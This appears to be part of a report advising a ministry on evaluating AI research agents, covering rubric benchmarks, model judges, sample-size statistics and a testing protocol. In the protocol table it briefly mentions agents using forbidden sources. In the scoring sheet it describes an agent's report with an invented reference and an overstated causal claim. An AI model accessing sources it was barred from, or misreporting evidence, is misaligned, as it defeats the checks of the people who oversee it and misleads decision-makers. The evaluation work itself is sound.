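The test result applies to one version of the whole system, including its search tool and instructions. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan changed parts of its research agent one at a time. Reorganising how the agent planned, researched and edited, while keeping the same model, raised its average score on three benchmarks from 47 to 58. Switching to a newer model then raised it to 62.

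Changes to a tool can also make it worse at a particular task, and the supplier may not announce them. The ministry should therefore rerun a small set of questions at regular intervals and after every known change. It should keep some questions unused for this purpose.

### Rubrics for whole reports

Most tests of complete reports use rubrics, which are lists of things a good report should contain or avoid. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests on subjects from business planning to history. Each criterion has a weight from −5, for a disastrous error, to +5, for something essential. A model judges whether the report meets each criterion, with half credit for partly meeting it:

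score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

A report can score highly under this formula despite a serious mistake. Suppose the rubric for the subsidy report has 24 positive criteria with an average weight of 3, totaling 72, and one criterion with a weight of −5 for claiming a large gain that the trials don't support. A report that meets every positive criterion but makes this claim scores 67 ÷ 72 = 93%, although it could lead the ministry to waste £42 million.

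Longer reports also tended to score higher, at least partly because they covered more criteria. The model judges agreed fairly well with human graders on yes-or-no decisions, scoring 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a "partly met" option lowered agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. Including short examples in the criteria improved agreement slightly, but having a model rewrite the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. A ministry should therefore write its own yes-or-no criteria and add a short example to each.

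*DeepResearch Bench II* has 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for judging whether a report contains the right information, analyses it well and presents it clearly. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. In January 2026, even the best systems met fewer than half of them. Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark, which uses 130 of the tasks, has since listed a top score of 56.1%.

Meituan tested its own agent and three others on both benchmarks in 2026, with these scores out of 100:

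| System | *ResearchRubrics*, overall | *DeepResearch Bench II*, overall | Information | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 64.9 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.2 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 72.9 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 |
| LongCat | 79.8 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 |

Every system scored much higher for presentation than for information, so a report's polish says little about what it has missed.

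*DeepResearch Bench II* treats one expert article as the truth. If that article overstated the effect of wage subsidies, an agent could earn credit for repeating the overstatement and lose credit for correcting it. The agent also gets no credit for finding a good trial that the article left out.

Newer benchmarks still concentrate on coverage. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 44,102 criteria built from Wikipedia to assess how broadly and deeply reports cover a subject. The best of 16 agents scored 57%. *RubricAtlas* (2026) checks which kinds of analysis are missing from a report. It leaves the validity of arguments out of its combined score because its rules for judging validity need further testing. *DEER* warns that model judges may miss errors that only a specialist would notice.

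### Tests of each stage

Shafqat and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and employment. These included research papers, industry reports, policy briefs and news articles, a mix closer to what a ministry reads than the material in most benchmarks. The systems had to pick the relevant documents, extract basic details, analyse each document and write a synthesis.

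No system was best at every task. Claude chose correctly whether to include a document 82.8% of the time. GPT-5 found the largest share of the relevant documents (91.8%) but included more irrelevant ones. About three-quarters of the documents were relevant, so a system that included everything would have done about as well as Gemini (74.2%) and NotebookLM (73.8%).

All the systems extracted titles and publishers well, but made more mistakes with authors and references. Their summaries of methods and main findings scored about 4 out of 5, while their accounts of limitations were weaker.

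This design shows where a tool needs help. But the extraction task didn't cover effect sizes, and the graders judged the syntheses on qualities such as coherence and coverage. A tool could do well on all four tasks and still treat an association as a causal effect.

The two-year medical evaluation was much larger, with 51,352 extracted data points. The AI systems typically captured 92% of the data points they should have, and what they captured was almost always accurate. When deciding from full texts which studies to include, they kept at least 99% of the relevant ones but excluded only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant ones. The developers had set them to err on the side of inclusion, so people still had to remove most of the irrelevant studies.

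### Field pilots

A pilot shows how a tool performs in real work. Avis and colleagues report on a service that produces research for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried AI tools on 19 pieces of work, mostly rapid evidence reviews based on six days of research. They rated each tool by how easy it was to use and how much it helped to answer the question:

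| Rating | Pieces of work |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 (21%) |
| Tolerable | 1 (5%) |
| Superficial | 11 (58%) |
| No use | 3 (16%) |

The tools helped most when researchers were getting to know a subject. Of the comments about speed, 44% were positive, compared with 22% of those about quality.

These results reflect what the researchers thought of the tools, because nobody scored the finished reviews against a reference standard. The pilot also barred researchers from uploading documents and from using AI to write the reviews, so it couldn't test the conclusions of a modern research agent. The pilot is still useful evidence that a tool may not fit the way people work, a problem that benchmarks miss. One of the three tools failed because the researchers tried to add it to an existing process.

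The Stockholm Environment Institute's work is on a much larger scale. In *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, Dzebo and Kappe (2026) describe a database of 81,758 summaries that the institute's tool extracted from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits. They report about 85% agreement between the tool and human coders, but that figure comes from the earlier test on four documents.

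Smaller models then label each summary. One label, "attribution", records how strongly a document credits an outcome to a policy. The model assigned the correct label to 80.4% of 102 test summaries (95% confidence interval: 72% to 87%). The institute had kept the source documents for these summaries out of training, which is good protection against leakage.

The brief's text and table report different accuracy figures. The text reports an average of 90% across the nine labels and 100% for agenda-setting, but the figures in the table average about 85%, with 79.7% for agenda-setting.

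The attribution label also describes only what a document claims. For example, a before-and-after study that credits the whole gain it measured to a subsidy would correctly get the label for strong attribution.

### Which evaluations measure causal conclusions

| Evaluation | What it compares | Does it measure causal conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | A report with criteria written for each request | Only if a criterion happens to cover one |
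| *DeepResearch Bench II* | A report with one expert article | Only as agreement with that article |
| Shafqat and colleagues | Decisions, details and summaries with experts' judgements | No |
| Avis and colleagues | Researchers' opinions of the tools | No |
| Dzebo and Kappe | Labels with human labels | It identifies causal claims but doesn't test them |
| MedEvidence | A model's answer with a medical review's conclusion | Yes, but only the direction of the effect |
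| *EconCausal* | A prediction with a published result | No, it measures prediction |
| SmoothScore | A conclusion with the documents cited for it | Partly, because it detects overstatement but not biased studies |
| Reversal tests | Conclusions from original and altered studies | They show whether the evidence mattered, but not whether the conclusion is right |

A ministry can borrow parts of these designs, but none of them measures how often an agent draws the right causal conclusion from policy research. To measure that, the ministry needs its own questions and reference answers.

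Published evaluations are often hard to copy because they leave out important details. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested models on 440 systematic review tasks. On a scale where 1 means complete reporting, the studies averaged 0.52 overall, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol.

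For 99.8% of the tasks, the studies did not report locking the test set before adjusting the prompts. Some researchers may have done so without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which scores to trust.

The studies made 837 claims about the models and gave 693 caveats. Two-thirds of the claims were weakly worded. For nearly half of the tasks, the studies claimed that the model was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications. Cautious wording doesn't make up for unreported methods, because a reader who doesn't know which model a study tested can't judge whether its result applies to today's tools.

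### How many claims to check

Suppose that about 10% of an agent's claims are wrong and the ministry wants to measure this rate to within 3 percentage points. If the claims are independent, the number it needs is:

n = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

Claims from the same report are rarely independent. If the agent mistakes an association for an effect, several of its claims will probably be wrong for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to allow for such groups when analysing results. For planning, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple formula for the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the number of claims needed:

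design effect = 1 + (claims per report − 1) × correlation within a report

With 10 claims per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The ministry then needs 384 × 2.8 ≈ 1,076 claims, or 108 reports. Other choices give:

| Claims checked per report | Claims needed | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 692 | 139 |
| 10 | 1,076 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,844 | 93 |

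Checking 20 claims per report instead of 10 adds 768 claims and reduces the number of reports needed by only 15, so it is rarely worthwhile. Even if the ministry checked every claim in very long reports, it would still need about 77 reports.

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the ministry should replace it with an estimate from a first batch of reports. The ministry would need only 56 reports if the correlation were 0.05, but 212 if it were 0.5. With 20 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to about 7 points, which is precise enough to identify a terrible tool but not to choose between two decent ones.

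Repeated runs also add less information than new questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a model's repeated judgements of one item. If five repeated judgements have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent judgements.

### Correcting for a fallible model judge

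At 15 minutes per claim, a person would need 269 hours to check 1,076 claims, so a ministry will be tempted to use a model judge instead. The share of claims the judge flags as wrong usually differs from the true error rate, because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct claims.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong claims (a sensitivity of 0.8) and passes 90% of correct ones (a specificity of 0.9). If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, it flags 160 of them, along with 80 of the 800 correct claims. It therefore flags 24% of all claims when only 20% are wrong. A third of its flags are false alarms, and it misses 40 wrong claims.

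Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula that works backwards from the flags:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 20%

Estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity have to come from claims that people have also checked. If people had checked 100 wrong claims and 100 correct ones, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 11% to 27%, even before allowing for correlation between claims from the same report. Having the model judge more claims would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human checks.

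In this example, people would do better without the model. If they checked a random sample of 200 claims, the interval would run from about 14% to 26%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues likewise find that their method beats human checking only in some conditions, depending on how accurate the judge is and how common errors are.

Comparing two tools is even riskier, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between them. Suppose a second tool also gets 20% of its claims wrong, but writes so smoothly that the judge flags only 60% of its wrong claims and 5% of its correct ones. The judge then flags 16% of the second tool's claims. If the ministry reuses the first tool's sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives an error rate of 0.06 ÷ 0.70, or about 9%. The second tool would seem to make less than half as many errors as the first, though both get 20% of their claims wrong.

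*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. In a test on biology questions, two model judges were much worse at assessing one model's answers than another's. Using the same correction for both sets of answers produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers before comparing the models.

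A model judge is still useful for deciding which claims people should read first. In the example with 1,000 claims, about two-thirds of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest.

### A one-page protocol

This protocol is for a ministry testing an agent before regular use:

| Step | Rule | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Write 50, with ten for each kind of right answer. Test on 40 and keep ten for later | Evidence that models miss null results. The numbers are a judgement |
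| Answers | Have two reviewers answer separately before the test, and accept both answers if they differ on a matter of judgement | Evidence that experts disagree. Accepting both is a judgement |
| Leakage | Block the published reviews, read the logs and lock the test set. Take half the questions from reviews published after the model's training | Evidence that agents use forbidden sources. The half is a judgement |
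| Runs | Run each question three times in new sessions | Evidence that runs differ. Three is a compromise with cost |
| Graders | Hide the tools' names, shuffle the reports and include some by people | Judgement, based on normal research practice |
| Claims | Have people check ten claims per report, and allow for grouping | Statistics, with a correlation estimated from the first reports |
| Model judge | Use one to choose what people read first. Before using it to estimate error rates, check it against people on each tool | Evidence that judges' accuracy differs between models |
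| Harm | Count decision-changing errors separately, and reject any report that contains one | Judgement about what the ministry can afford |
| Retests | Use the spare questions every three months and after any known change | Evidence that changes affect scores. The interval is a judgement |

Forty questions with three runs each produce 120 reports and 1,200 claims. If the reports were independent, the margin of error around a 10% error rate would be just under 3 percentage points. Reports on the same question will share some mistakes, so a margin of 3 to 4 points is more realistic.

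### A scoring sheet for the wage-subsidy report

The ministry also needs rules for accepting individual reports. A scoping note, which helps officials decide what to look into next, can tolerate gaps that a spending decision can't. This sheet applies both sets of rules to the agent's original report and to the corrected version, using details supposed in earlier examples and a few new ones:

| Check | Original report | Corrected report | Rule for a scoping note | Rule for a £60 million decision |
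|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | No plan or log | Plan and log saved | Search log | Plan and log |
| Search | Two of three trials | All three trials | Most known studies | Every known trial, plus an independent search |
| References | One of four is invented | All are real | All are real | All are real |
| Main claim | Overstated | Matches the trials | No decision-changing error | The same, with every causal claim checked by a person |
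| Risk of bias | Not rated | Two people rated each trial | Study designs stated | Ratings by two people |
| Size of effect | "Substantially" | 1.5 points (−0.1 to 3.1), moderate certainty | Rough size | Estimate, interval and certainty |
| Mechanism | Untested but stated as fact | Labelled as untested | Labelled if untested | Tested if the scheme's design depends on it |
| New setting | Not discussed | Main differences listed | Study settings named | Main differences assessed |
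| Influence of the prior | Not tested | The agent kept to its prior on 17 of 40 test questions | Warning to readers | Passes the swap test, or two people reach the same conclusion from the studies |

The original report fails both sets of rules. Either the invented reference or the word "substantially" is enough to fail it, even as a scoping note.

The corrected report is good enough for a scoping note that carries a warning, but it still fails the last check for the spending decision. Two people should read the three trials and write their own conclusion without seeing the agent's. If they also find a gain of about 1.5 points, the ministry can rely on that figure, because it no longer depends on the agent.

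The ministry should apply the stricter rules even though the corrected report advises against spending the money, because rejecting a good scheme would also do harm.

Experiments support the rules on overstated claims, risk of bias and the model's prior. Where to draw the line between a scoping note and a spending decision, and how much checking each needs, are matters of judgement. The ministry should revise those judgements as it learns how often reports that passed the checks turn out to be wrong.
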